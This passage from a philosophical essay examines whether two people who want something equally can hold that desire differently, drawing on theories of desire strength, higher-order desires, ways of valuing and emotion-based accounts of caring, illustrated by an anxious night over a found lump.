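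This model comes closest of all these to describing a way of holding a value. The animal's behaviour can change while the values it has learned for each action stay the same, because a different system controls its behaviour. The model also resembles Carlsmith's guess that clinging occurs when part of the mind takes control of a matter away from ordinary deliberation. But the fixed response in this model is withdrawal, which fits the woman who puts off calling the doctor better than the one who searches all night. To explain the searcher, we would have to suppose that checking can also be a defensive reflex, and show that she keeps checking after she has stopped expecting it to help.

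## Whether the strength of a desire is one quantity

Carlsmith's two people want equally to be free of cancer, but "equally" could refer to how often they think about their health, how much feeling they have when they do, or how ready they are to act for its sake. If the strength of a desire covers several such things, the two could be equal in some and unequal in others. We might then be able to explain the difference between them without supposing that they hold the desire in different ways.

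According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual view is that the stronger of two desires is the one a person is disposed to act on, other things being equal, when she believes she can satisfy either but not both. But each theory of desire suggests its own measure of strength. In *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, Burdman argues that there are at least five measures and that none is more fundamental than the others.

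### Feeling, valuation and motivation

Intensity of feeling is an obvious measure of a desire's strength, since hunger and sexual desire feel urgent when they are strong. Burdman adapts a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele to show that it can't be the only measure. A psychiatrist is attracted to a patient, but thinks that acting on the attraction would be wrong and could damage her career. She may feel the attraction most intensely even if her desires to do right and keep her career are stronger.

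Expectations also affect feeling. Burdman has few stronger desires than to see a daughter again, but this desire stays in the background during a day of writing, because nothing threatens their reunion. If the reunion were suddenly in doubt, Burdman would feel agitated and desperate. Smokers likewise report more craving when they expect a chance to smoke soon. Burdman concludes that in such cases a belief changes but the strength of the desire does not. This seems to conflict with counting felt intensity as one dimension of strength, since the desire would then have become stronger in one respect. To say that it stays equally strong, we need some other measure, such as how much Burdman would give up to see her.

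The desperate parent resembles the all-night searcher, but expectations explain the parent's desperation, and they can't explain the searcher's if she and the calm person really have the same beliefs.

We could instead measure a desire's strength by how a person feels when she gets what she wants or learns that she won't. Someone who thought she didn't care about a promotion may discover from her joy that she wanted it badly. But a depressed friend may want you to do well and still be unable to feel joy at your promotion.

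Another measure is how good the person takes the thing to be. Some philosophers hold that desiring something involves believing it good, which suggests that a desire is as strong as the person's commitment to that belief. But infants and animals want things, and they may have no beliefs about goodness. A depressed man who thinks he deserves nothing good may also strongly want bad things to happen to him. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder instead place the valuation in the brain's learning system. On their theory, to desire something is to treat it as a reward in learning, and a stronger desire corresponds to a larger reward. The depressed man's brain can therefore treat misfortune as a reward while he judges it to be bad. Burdman accepts that people sometimes mean this by strength, but not that it is the essence of strength. One reason for doubt is that the theory seems to imply that nobody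 ever consciously experiences a desire.

The most popular measure of a desire's strength is motivational force, its power to make someone try to get what she wants. We can't simply infer it from her behaviour, because she may act on a stronger desire instead. It also leaves out desires that no action of hers could satisfy, such as a mathematician's desire for a conjecture to be true. And it measures a desire only while the desire is active. A student who wants to graduate still wants to while she is asleep, whereas a pregnant woman who doesn't usually like strawberries may crave them intensely one afternoon and never again.

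### Persistence and recurrence

Philosophers call a lasting desire like the student's a standing desire. Burdman proposes two further measures for such desires. Persistence is how long a desire lasts and how well it withstands whatever might undermine it. Professional athletes, for example, still want to win after years of strict diets, daily training and pressure. Recurrence is how often the desire becomes active. Burdman imagines Renata, a teenage guitarist who wants an electric guitar. Several times a day she finds herself comparing models, picturing people's reactions and planning how to get the money, and she has trouble thinking about something else.

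Addiction shows that a desire can recur often without being strong in other ways. In studies, people with addictions rarely rate their cravings near the top of the scale, and they can typically resist any single craving. According to Burdman, giving up a drug is hard largely because the cravings keep coming back. In another of Burdman's cases, someone badly wants a war to stop but is sure that nothing she does could help. She feels no inclination to act, but news of the war always catches her attention and thoughts of it keep returning.

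Recurrence may explain the lump case without any new kind of attitude. Suppose two women have the same beliefs, think cancer equally bad and would give up the same amount to avoid it. In one night the thought of the lump comes to one of them 60 times and to the other three times. Each time it brings an equally mild urge to look something up, which either woman resists 95% of the time. The woman with three urges has an 86% chance of getting through the night without searching, and the woman with 60 has a 5% chance. Recurrence also explains why the woman in the lump case rereads the same three pages, since each return of the thought brings another urge, whether or not there is anything new to read.

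But a person can think about something often without clinging to it. Renata enjoys thinking about her guitar, and on Carlsmith's account, a bereaved person may think about the dead all day and need not be clinging. Burdman suggests that people differ in how easily cues set off their desires, but otherwise leaves open why some desires recur more than others. If the lump keeps coming to mind because the searcher keeps struggling against the thought, then how she holds her desire causes the frequent thoughts, so their frequency can't replace it as an explanation.

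### Is there still a concept of strength?

Burdman argues by dissociation, as Carlsmith does, and the argument has a similar weakness, because two signs of a single thing can also vary separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants a child, Cecilia, to do well. He is readier to act for her benefit when he is wide awake than when he is sleepy, and the thought of a dog biting her upsets him more than the thought of her getting chicken pox, even if he considers the harms similar. Yet he doesn't seem to want her welfare any less when he is tired. So feeling, motivation and recurrence may all be imperfect signs of one underlying strength. Burdman's cases don't rule this out, but anyone who believes it has to say what the underlying quantity is. Arpaly and Schroeder's candidate is the size of the reward in learning.

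Critics may also complain that an open-ended list leaves us with no clear concept of strength. Burdman answers that desires may simply have many dimensions, and that critics would need a good argument against this view. Theorists of emotion provide a precedent, since they increasingly treat an emotion as a combination of feeling, evaluation and motivation. The relevant dimension depends on the purpose of the question, so a doctor treating addiction has reason to ask how often cravings occur. Burdman admits that this makes the ordinary idea of strength somewhat ambiguous, but claims only that the dimensions are conceptually distinct. Researchers would have to use questionnaires and brain studies to find out whether the dimensions rise and fall together in practice.

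This is a fair defence of having several dimensions, but it leaves open how to combine them. In *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*, Baker imagines someone who would be very happy to find her office clean but has no motivation to clean it. The same person goes out in the rain for a cup of coffee that will give her hardly any satisfaction. Baker has no clear intuition about whether she wants the clean office or the coffee more, and suspects that motivation and feeling share no common scale. Even feelings are hard to compare. Pride in a first marathon is plainly more intense than the pleasure of a mediocre sitcom, but it is unclear what it would mean to be exactly as proud of the run as pleased by the chance to watch television.

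If so, there may often be no fact about which desire is strongest, especially in large decisions such as whether to have children. Yet these are the decisions in which people most often ask themselves what they want. Baker's solution is that a person's judgement about what she wants most can help make itself true. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a law that bans vehicles from a park without making clear whether skateboards count as vehicles. A judge who rules that they do is interpreting the law, but the ruling also settles what the law is, because officials then follow it. Someone who concludes that she wants children more than her freedom may similarly start to plan and act in ways that make her conclusion true.

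This supports Schwarz's point that having to choose can give a person a single ranking, but it weakens the idea that the ranking measures strengths she already had. The von Neumann–Morgenstern method doesn't rescue that idea, since it registers feeling and recurrence only through their effect on her choices.

### Being disposed to act and being attracted

Philosophers have long suspected that "want" has two meanings. Justin Gosling imagined a man who is longing for a country walk when a note arrives from an acquaintance in a deep depression. He reluctantly visits the acquaintance, and says later that he didn't want to go at all. That sounds true, but so does the objection that he must have wanted to go more than he wanted the walk, since nobody forced him.

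In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), Heathwood explains this by distinguishing two kinds of desire. To want something in the behavioural sense is to be disposed to try to bring it about. The strength of such a desire depends on what the person would choose, so whatever she voluntarily does is what she most wanted to do. To want something in the sense of genuine attraction is to find it appealing and be at least a little enthusiastic about it. The strength of this kind of desire is how appealing she finds its object. Gosling wanted the visit only in the behavioural sense.

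Heathwood applies the distinction to the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Four cases make trouble for this theory if "want" has its behavioural sense:

- You let a friend have the last slice of pizza and never regret it, though you crave it all evening. You got what you most wanted, yet you seem to have made a sacrifice.
- In an example of Derek Parfit's, someone wakes every morning with a strong desire for a drug that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and always has a supply. Giving him this desire and then satisfying it daily doesn't seem to benefit him.
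- A smoker who is giving up spends a month doing what he most wants to do at every moment, which is not to smoke, and has a miserable month.
- Lois, at a museum, overhears a remark about how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and agrees. She would pay more to avoid this than for almost anything else she wants that day, but the mere fact that no dinosaur eats her doesn't make her day any better.

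If only genuine attraction counts, the theory gives plausible answers. You gave up a benefit, because having the pizza appealed to you and your friend's having it didn't. The addict gains nothing if the drug has no appeal for him. The smoker's most appealing option was the one he kept refusing. Lois feels no real aversion to something she knows can't happen.

Heathwood's theory implies that a being that played chess to win but didn't mind losing, much like IBM's Deep Blue, would get no benefit from winning or from anything else. Heathwood accepts this surprising consequence. Economists have often preferred the behavioural sense of desire because they can measure it through choices, but Heathwood remarks that ease of measurement isn't evidence that a theory of welfare is true.

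Heathwood compares genuine attraction to what David Hume called the violent passions. Hume judged how violent passions are by "the disorder they occasion in the temper" and observed that uncertainty makes them more violent. This comparison raises a difficulty in the lump case. If the searcher's agitation makes her aversion to cancer stronger in the sense relevant to welfare, a benign result would benefit her more than it would benefit the calm person. Letting go beforehand would reduce the good the result could do her. That seems wrong if, as Carlsmith says, the calm person cares just as much. Heathwood could reply that someone can be deeply averse to cancer without being frantic about it. But then we need to measure at least three things separately, her disposition to act, her aversion and her agitation.

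### Confidence, importance and stability

Carlsmith argues that desire must have some feature besides strength. Michael Smith started from a similar thought but concluded, in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2004, first published in 2002), that judgements about what is good can't be desires, because desires don't have enough structure.

Makins (2021), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, sets out Smith's argument against non-cognitivism, the view that evaluative judgements are attitudes like desire rather than beliefs. According to the argument, these judgements vary in three ways. Certitude is how confident a person is in a judgement. Importance is how good or bad she judges something to be. She may be equally sure that lying and torture are wrong, yet think torture far worse. Robustness is how well her confidence holds up as she reflects and learns more. A belief that an act is good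 can vary in all three ways, because she can be more or less confident that the act is good to a greater or lesser degree. But a desire, according to Smith, varies only in strength and in its stability over time. Stability can represent robustness, but strength can't represent both certitude and importance, because they vary independently.

Burdman's longer list doesn't help non-cognitivists much in accounting for certitude. Persistence is close to robustness, but feeling something intensely or thinking of it often is not the same as being sure of it.

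Valuing something might be desiring to desire it, with certitude as the strength of this second-order desire and importance as the strength of the desire the person wants to have. Smith replied that it would be just as reasonable to swap the two. The proposal also gets motivation wrong. A desire that a person merely wants to have doesn't yet move her, so she would always act on her stronger second-order desire, and importance would make no difference. But people sometimes act on a faint belief that something is very important, and sometimes on a firm belief about something minor.

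Tresan (2003), in *Commentary on Michael Smith's "Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation"*, offers a version that avoids the second problem. Importance is the strength of a person's existing first-order desire, and certitude is at least partly the strength of her desire to act on it. Suppose her desires for autonomy and pleasure have strengths of 10 and 9, and her desires to act on them have strengths of 2 and 6. Adding the strengths gives 12 for autonomy and 15 for pleasure, so she chooses pleasure, although she thinks autonomy slightly better. If her desire for autonomy had a strength of 30, autonomy would win by 32 to 15. So either certitude or importance can prevail. Tresan answers the charge of arbitrariness by saying that if we have good reasons to accept non-cognitivism, and a higher-order desire is the closest thing to certitude, we have a reason to identify certitude with that desire.

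Others bring in beliefs. Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, suggests that a desire counts as an evaluative judgement if it rests on the thought that an improved version of oneself, perhaps cleverer and fully informed, would share it. On this view, certitude is one's confidence that the improved self would want something, and importance is how much that self would want it. Lenman is sure that his improved self would want him to quit smoking, but has no idea whether it would want him to marry. How strongly the actual person wants to do what the improved self would want is separate from both, which leaves room for weakness of will.

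Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, similarly combines approval of whatever a certain kind of advisor would recommend with a belief about what that would be. Certitude is then ordinary confidence in the belief. The account has no obvious place for a person's doubt about whether she has chosen the right kind of advisor. Ridge replies that this problem affects few everyday judgements, and that it isn't clear that certitude about something so abstract is part of common sense.

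Andrew Sepielli tries to find enough structure without adding beliefs. *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists* (2012) argues that any non-cognitivism with a chance of explaining how moral words work in complex sentences, such as "if lying is wrong, so is bluffing", can also answer Smith. Sepielli uses Mark Schroeder's general attitude of "being for", on which to think murder wrong is to be for blaming people for murder. The degree of being for is certitude, and the degree of blame is importance. In *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, Bykvist and Olson (2012) illustrate this with someone who is strongly for weakly blaming people who don't pay their taxes. She is sure that not paying is a minor wrong.

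The view that certainty in a moral claim is the strength of a desire faces several objections. Certainty has a maximum, but we can always imagine wanting something more. A person who becomes depressed may favour praising charity work less strongly without being any less sure that it is right. And a utilitarian may be certain that murder is wrong but not favour blaming murderers, because he thinks blame does more harm than good. Ridge once held a similar view, on which confidence in a moral claim consists in motivation to act on it, but later replaced it with one on which non-cognitivists can say exactly what their opponents say about certitude. *Quasi-realism and normative certitude* criticises this later view.

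Makins accepts none of these additions but still denies that desires vary only in strength and stability. According to Makins, Smith missed ambivalence. Psychologists used to measure attitudes on a single scale from negative to positive. In 1972 K. J. Kaplan proposed measuring the two sides separately, which distinguishes someone with strong feelings both ways from someone who doesn't care. Makins's main example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who, during the Second World War, had to choose between joining the Free French Forces and staying with his mother. He had strong reasons for both and felt torn.

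Ambivalence increases as the conflicting reasons become stronger and more evenly matched. Makins argues that it can fill the role of low certitude, since it comes in degrees, changes over time and differs from the strength of a desire. It also affects motivation as low certitude would. In studies of diet, smoking and drug use, people's attitudes predicted their behaviour less well when they were more ambivalent.

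Makins is right that there is more to desire than strength and stability, but ambivalence doesn't seem to be the same as doubt. Sartre's student might have been certain that he had both duties. And someone can wonder whether it is wrong to kill insects while feeling little pull either way. Makins thinks such purely intellectual doubts are rare outside philosophy, which may be true but doesn't explain them.

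Ambivalence may help us understand the lump case more than it helps us answer Smith. A woman who badly wants her biopsy result and also dreads it might be as close to indifferent about opening the letter as someone who hardly cares what it contains. A single number for her preference would not show the difference between them. Carlsmith's remark about people who cling in relation to both options seems to describe her.

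### More strength or a different manner

We can test whether clinging is a dimension of a desire's strength or a manner of holding the desire by asking whether clinging to something more amounts to wanting it more. This is a better test than whether clinging comes in degrees, since confidence also comes in degrees and is not a kind of strength. If one person has wanted to emigrate for ten years and another for a week, and they are otherwise alike, it is natural to say that the first wants it more. Carlsmith would deny that a person who clings to something more thereby wants it more.

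People may disagree about the result of this test. Burdman treats desperation as part of the felt intensity of a strong desire, and a friend might say that the searcher must really want to be well. Carlsmith could answer that feelings differ in quality as well as intensity. Grief, for example, can be as intense as panic without being clenched.

This is partly a choice of words. Heathwood remarks that we could describe either two kinds of desire or one kind with two magnitudes, and translate between the two descriptions. Similarly, we could call clinging a sixth dimension of strength. But if we count every difference in how people want things as a difference in strength, then desire varies only in strength by definition. Unlimited redescription caused the same problem for expected utility theory.

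A more informative question is whether people still differ when all five of Burdman's dimensions are equal. Carlsmith doesn't say that the two people in the lump case think about the lump equally often or feel equally strongly about it, so the case doesn't settle this. Suppose the thought comes to each of them 40 times in a night and is equally painful to both, but one lets it pass and returns to her book while the other reaches for her phone. Someone who explains the difference by strength of desire can say that the second woman has a stronger urge at that moment. But this is an urge to check, not a stronger desire for health, so the explanation now relies on an additional desire. She may also wish she didn't have the urge, and for philosophers such as Harry Frankfurt, whether she wants a desire to move her is a different question from how strong it is.

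## Valuing as more than wanting

The searcher wishes she didn't have her urge, and we couldn't learn that from how strong the urge is. Some philosophers argue from cases like this that valuing something is more than wanting it, however strongly. Depending on the account, a person who values something also takes a view of her own desires, is open to certain emotions, or treats the thing in a way that fits what it is. If they are right, two women could want equally to be free of cancer and still differ in how they value their health.

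### Wanting a desire to move you

Frankfurt observed in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that saying someone wants to do something conveys very little. She may feel nothing at the prospect, sincerely deny wanting to do it, or even prefer death to doing it. Frankfurt therefore distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do or not to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have some first-order desire. He defined a person's will as the first-order desire that actually moves her, or would move her if she acted.

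Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug so that he can understand them better. He doesn't want to take the drug, and he may arrange things so that he can't. By contrast, a man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work must already have that desire, and he wants it to determine what he does. Frankfurt calls this stronger kind of wish a second-order volition, and holds that nobody is a person without such volitions.

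Frankfurt describes two addicts who have the same physical addiction and always give in to it. One hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants his desire to refrain to prevail, although it never does. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may feel the same conflict and may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he never considers which desire he wants to act on. The two men's desires could match exactly in strength, and a stronger craving would not make the unwilling addict favour it any more. A measure of strength therefore leaves out his opposition to the craving.

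It is unclear why a second-order desire should count as what a person really wants, since it is only another desire, and he might have a third-order desire to be rid of it. In lecture notes from Pomona College, the lecturer asks why anyone should stop at the second order, and whether a person might sometimes be freer when she acts on a desire she wishes she didn't have. In a 1980 example from A. C. W. Bethel, someone longs for a Porsche, wishes he didn't long for such things, and decides he ought to get rid of that wish because it is spoiling his fun.

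Frankfurt replied that a person can identify decisively with one of his desires, which leaves no further question at higher levels. In later essays, as Greenspan explains, Frankfurt developed this into the idea of wholehearted identification, which resolves any conflict at the upper level. This stops the regress, but the account now relies on identification where it had relied on second-order desires, and it isn't obvious that identifying with a desire is itself a kind of desiring.

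Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires are just more desires in the conflict, with no special standing. He instead distinguished two sources of motivation, roughly Plato's reason and appetite. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, make a life good and defensible. They concern how to live, not which desires to have, so they don't start a regress of higher-order desires. She acts unfreely when her own motives keep her from what she most values.

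*Valuing and Believing Valuable* (Kubala 2017) reports that Watson later came to think he had confused valuing something with judging it good, since people can judge a thing good without being moved by it. Someone may sincerely think the Icelandic sagas are a great achievement and not want to read them. Watson's original account does fit a searcher who thinks at three in the morning that she ought to be asleep. But on that account, the difference between her and the calm woman is not a difference in values, because in a moment of calm reflection both might describe a good life in the same way.

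David Lewis explains valuing in terms of desire alone. In *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009, first published in 1989), he holds that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that something is a value just in case we would tend to value it in ideal conditions. So an addict who wants a drug but wishes he didn't does not value it, which seems right. Frankfurt's physician is a harder case for Lewis, because the physician desires to desire the drug but surely doesn't value it. Lewis could answer that the physician wants the craving only as a means to helping his patients.

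People can also want to change their desires for no deep reason. Smith (1989), in a paper also called *Dispositional Theories of Value*, distinguished disliking from disapproving. Smith finds constant grinning annoying but doesn't think that people who grin are making a mistake, and would readily lose the distaste given a method and a motive. But disapproving of a person who cares nothing for justice means thinking that she is insensitive to reasons she has. Similarly, the searcher may merely dislike her urge, as she might dislike a taste for sweets, or she may think that she is misjudging her reasons by having it. In both cases she desires not to have the urge, so Lewis's formula doesn't distinguish them.

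### Rankings of rankings

In "Rational Fools" (1977), Amartya Sen complained that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, sum up what he thinks should be done and describe what he does. Sen wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions might be perfectly consistent but "must be a bit of a fool", in a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006).

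John Harsanyi had already given each person two orderings, one for ethical preferences and one for subjective preferences. According to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), Sen thought this an advance, but objected that it gives a person no basis for choosing when the two orderings conflict. Sen proposed that people also rank the rankings. Suppose a woman's actual ranking puts searching above sleep. She might rank the opposite ordering, with sleep above searching, higher than her own. In doing so, she would express a judgement about how she ought to choose, even if she doesn't live up to it.

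Sen's use of several rankings, including a ranking of rankings, helps answer the complaint that a single ranking of outcomes leaves out much of what a person values. But each of these rankings still gives only an order, so they don't address the complaint that desires have features besides object and strength.

In *Preferences among Preferences* (1974), Richard Jeffrey put both levels into one ranking. In Jeffrey's decision theory people rank propositions, and "I prefer sleep to searching" is a proposition. A woman can therefore rank searching above sleep, and also rank preferring sleep above preferring to search. One objection is that a rational person could hardly have this combination. Suppose searching is worth 6 to her and sleep 5, and she will do whichever she prefers. Preferring to search is then worth 6, since it leads her to search, and preferring sleep is worth 5, so she should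 be glad that she prefers to search. She can rank preferring sleep higher only if it is worth more than one extra point to her apart from what it leads to, perhaps because she is ashamed of preferring to search.

Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, models pride and shame of this sort directly. The value of choosing option x from menu A is

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)),

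where v measures how good each option is according to the person's ideal preference, and r(A) is the option on the menu against which she judges her choice. Suppose v is 10 for sleep and 4 for searching. If she always judges herself against the best option, choosing sleep is worth 10 − 10 = 0 and choosing to search is worth 4 − 10 = −6. She can feel guilt but never pride, so if there is any chance that she will give in, she would rather have no phone in the room. If she judges herself against the worst option, choosing sleep is worth 6 and choosing to search is worth 0. She would then keep the phone by her bed for the sake of ignoring it.

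In Ji's model, preferring to have a preference means preferring to behave as if one had it. Ji distinguishes this from caring about someone's desires. In Ji's example, a wife would be upset if her husband left the dishes undone on purpose, and she might also be upset that he dislikes doing them, even when he does them willingly. The searcher may have both kinds of complaint about herself. Ji's formula can represent her wish to put the phone down, but not her wish to lie there unafraid.

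### Wishing to be calm, and approving of the anxiety

Hierarchical accounts are partly right about an anxious woman who wishes she were calm, but they don't identify what she wants to be rid of. She doesn't want to lose her desire to be free of cancer, or even to stop it from motivating her, since it will get her to the doctor. The calm woman may never have considered her own desires, and could be a wanton about her health and still be calm. We can locate the difference between the two women in the hierarchy only if we treat the urge to search as a separate desire, which the anxious woman has and rejects. This is the explanation from an additional desire, with a second-order volition added.

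She can also cling to the wish to be calm. Frankfurt describes the unwilling addict as struggling desperately against his craving, and people who can't sleep often try desperately to relax. If a person can hold a second-order desire tightly or lightly, then clinging can't simply be a conflict between a desire and a higher-order one.

Another woman might approve of her anxiety, perhaps because her child has the lump and she thinks a good mother would be up all night. She resembles a third addict of Frankfurt's, who is delighted to be addicted. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, this willing addict would do whatever was necessary to regain his desire for the drug if he lost it. The mother might likewise make herself anxious again if she noticed she was growing calm. Frankfurt held that the willing addict's will isn't free, because he would crave the drug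 whether or not he wanted to, but that he still takes it "freely and of his own free will".

Sripada (2017) explains in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that philosophers who tie moral responsibility to control should judge the two addicts alike, since neither can help what he does. Those who tie it to self-expression can judge them differently. By the self-expression standard, the mother's anxiety is more her own than the anxiety of a woman who fights it. But whether someone endorses her state is separate from whether she clings. By Carlsmith's standard both women may be clinging equally, because approving of a clenched feeling doesn't loosen it.

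### Love, respect and use

Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) distinguishes ways of valuing things rather than levels of desire. People love their children, respect their colleagues, admire a pianist and use a hammer. Anderson holds that these are different ways of valuing, not amounts of one attitude, and that goods differ in how we should value them as well as in how much. A man whose wife has found a lump may, out of love, want her to have it examined tomorrow. But respect gives him a reason to leave the decision to her, and loving her more would not by itself make him respect her more.

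*Making Sense of Value* (Piper, 1996), a review of the book, explains the theory. To value a person or thing intrinsically is to have a complex of favourable attitudes towards it. Each way of valuing has its own standards for perception, emotion, deliberation, desire and conduct. Parents who love their children are proud when the children achieve something, alarmed when they are in danger, and disposed to rescue them. Parents who felt this pride but only regret when their children were in danger could not properly be said to value them. On this theory, something is valuable if it makes sense for someone to value it.

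Action is then rational when it adequately expresses such attitudes. This reverses the order of explanation in decision theory, where a person acts for the sake of the outcomes she ranks highest. Anderson thinks that, for the most part, it makes sense to value a state of affairs only because it makes sense to care about the people, animals or things involved in it. Someone may cherish an ugly bracelet because a friend gave it to her, and if the friend became an enemy, it would make sense to stop.

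Anderson also claims that a person can value something in a particular way only if she takes part in a social practice with norms for expressing that kind of valuing. To honour someone, for example, one has to do what counts socially as honouring her. Piper accepts this for honouring, which resembles promising, but not for valuing in general. Piper describes a television advertisement in which a man takes a woman to a candlelit dinner and gives her a jewel box containing a pin with a clown's face. He plainly values her, though he may lack any conventional way to show what he means. Anderson herself says that a society without adequate norms for expressing its members' considered valuations should invent some, which implies that people can have those valuations before the norms exist.

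In the lump case, both women may love their lives. People can love anxiously or calmly, so Anderson's distinctions don't correspond to Carlsmith's. Anderson's theory still gives a reason to criticize the searcher, who loses sleep that night and learns nothing, and so expresses care for her health rather badly. Piper notices that Anderson uses "makes sense" both for attitudes we can understand and for what someone should do. Given the searcher's fear, her search makes sense in the first way but not the second.

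Economists can reply to Anderson that people still have to choose between the things they value. A doctor who loves her daughter, respects her patients and enjoys the opera has only one evening, and however she spends it, she gives up something else. If her choices over many evenings are consistent enough, a utility function will represent them, and we can use it to work out the rates at which she trades love, respect and enjoyment against one another. Schwarz's argument that a person's motives must somehow be weighed together leads to the same conclusion.

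Anderson answers that it may be rational to choose either of two options when each adequately expresses what the person values, and that it makes no sense to maximise the value of goods that have no common measure. A simple test is to imagine a patient who can't decide between an operation and careful monitoring, and is then offered a free taxi home after the operation. If she had thought the options exactly equal, the taxi should settle the matter. If she still can't decide, she didn't think them equal, and the single scale looks doubtful. A defender of the scale can say that she was merely unsure of her own rate of exchange, and experiments on how the brain compares options may bear on that. But even an exact rate wouldn't make love and respect amounts of one thing, just as pricing bread and shoes doesn't make them serve the same need.

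### Being open to fear

Samuel Scheffler's essay *Valuing* (2010) makes certain emotions a condition of valuing. As Kubala sets out the account, someone who values a thing for its own sake meets four conditions:

1. She believes that it is good, valuable or worthy.
2. She is susceptible to a range of emotions about it, depending on the circumstances.
3. She is disposed to experience these emotions as merited.
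4. She is disposed to treat certain considerations about it as reasons for action when they are relevant.

A person who values going to the opera thinks it worthwhile and gives it some priority in her plans. She may be ecstatic at the end of *Götterdämmerung* and disappointed when bad weather cancels a performance, and she isn't embarrassed by these reactions. Helm similarly explains caring and valuing through rational patterns of emotion. Such accounts help explain why people value far fewer things than they judge valuable. A person can judge any number of things good, but she has limited time and capacity for emotion.

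If Scheffler is right, a woman who could hear that she might have cancer and feel nothing, then or later, would not fully value her life, whatever she said or did. This supports Kurth's judgement that a wholly untroubled child would be disturbingly detached from the decision about their mother. It doesn't count against Carlsmith's calm woman, because Scheffler's view requires only a disposition to feel some fear. She grants that cancer would be terrible, may well have been frightened when she first felt the lump, and would be frightened again if the doctor called her back. Valuing something may therefore involve some anxiety, but it need not involve a whole night of it.

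The searcher raises a problem for the third condition. She may think her panic is absurd, just as an opera-goer might be embarrassed by her own tears. Taken strictly, the condition would imply that she doesn't value her health, which can't be right. Scheffler could say that she finds her fear appropriate but too intense. But then we need a standard for how much fear is appropriate, and the four conditions don't include one.

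Kubala argues against the first condition. In his example, Rafael thinks that professional sport is a waste of time, but he is living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship and gets caught up in it. He watches matches, learns about the German players and is frustrated when Spain scores in the final. None of this embarrasses him, and when someone asks whether following football is worthwhile, he still says no. His emotions are about the matches, which suggests that he values more than the excitement of the tournament. We could check by seeing whether he keeps watching football once it is over. Kubala concludes that Rafael values football without believing it valuable.

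An objector could say that Rafael must believe, without noticing it, that football is good. Kubala answers that we could attribute this belief to him only on the basis of his emotions and behaviour, so these would still come first in the explanation. That seems right, and it helps make sense of Carlsmith's petty person, who can be deeply invested in a slight that she would call trivial if asked. It also means that neither her judgement of importance nor her emotion is a reliable measure, on its own, of how much she cares.

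### For whose sake

Two people can want the same thing equally strongly but differ in for whose sake they want it. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, calls this the desire's target. A father, for example, may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own. Philosophers usually treat desire as a relation with three places, D(A, x, s), meaning that agent A desires that x be so with strength s. Barrett adds a fourth place for the target, t, to give D(A, x, s, t). Some desires, such as a wish for there to be beauty in the world, may have no particular target.

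A sceptic can say that the father just has a different basic desire in each case. He wants either to bask in her success or for her to enjoy it, and the award is a means to that. Barrett replies with the example of a friend's child in danger. You might want the child to be safe for the child's sake, for the parent's sake or for nobody's in particular, and none of these desires need be a means to anything else. This reply assumes that we find such basic desires intelligible, as most people probably do. But the sceptic can still ask whether you would want the child to be safe if the parent had stopped caring. If the answer depends on whose sake you want it for, a detailed enough ranking of outcomes can express at least part of the difference.

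Barrett uses targets to repair the theory that people benefit from getting what they want. In Derek Parfit's case, you meet a sick stranger on a train and come to want the stranger to recover. The theory implies that you are better off if the stranger recovers, even if you never hear of it. Barrett would count only what you want for your own sake. This restriction also explains why giving up the last slice of pizza was a sacrifice, if you wanted your friend to have it for your friend's sake. But it doesn't replace Heathwood's restriction to genuine attraction. Lois presumably wants for her own sake not to be eaten by a dinosaur, so Barrett's restriction alone would not exclude that desire.

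A mother with a lump may want to live for her own sake and for her children's. On Barrett's view, if she is cured, she benefits only to the extent that she wanted to live for her own sake, although her children may benefit too. The target of a desire, meaning the person for whose sake we want something, doesn't explain why people cling to what they want. A parent who telephones her child five times a day may want reassurance for herself, but parents can also be frantic purely for a child's sake and fairly calm about their own health. The target may still be the clearest example of a feature that desires have besides object and strength, since we can describe it without appealing to how anything feels.

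### Ways of caring

St. Jules uses "ways of caring" to mean all the ways something can seem good, bad, better or worse to someone. They include pleasure, unpleasant feeling, desire, moral judgement, conscious approval and perhaps dispositions to any of these. A parent may accept torture for a child's sake out of a sense of duty, and a theory of welfare that counted only pleasure would leave out what the parent cares about. St. Jules would count all the ways of caring, so animals that feel but make no moral judgements would matter, and so would artificial minds that consciously approved and disapproved of things without emotion.

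St. Jules holds that the object of an attitude matters, not the attitude itself. If a mother and her child are distressed because someone has separated them, it is best to reunite them, not to drug them until they feel better. Likewise, a sedative would calm the searcher without doing anything about the cancer she fears. Her fear is bad for her only if she also minds being afraid. Most people do, and St. Jules allows that unpleasant feelings may always bring a desire to be rid of them. In that case, even the mother who approves of staying up all night has something to gain from calm. She hates the feeling but judges it right, and St. Jules sees no reason to let either of these ways of caring automatically override the other.

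St. Jules also suggests that we could measure how much someone cares emotionally by the intensity of the feeling. A doctor with one early appointment to give would then have more reason to give it to the frantic woman than to the calm one, although both care equally by Carlsmith's description. St. Jules mentions the possible correction of using the intensity a person would feel if her perceptions and beliefs were accurate. That would discount panic based on a mistake, but it wouldn't change the comparison between two women who already have the same accurate beliefs. The calm woman might care more in some other way, for instance by judging more firmly that an early death would be a great loss. To compare the two women overall, the doctor would then need a way to weigh feeling against judgement, and St. Jules leaves open how to do that.

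## Craving and caring in Buddhist and Stoic thought

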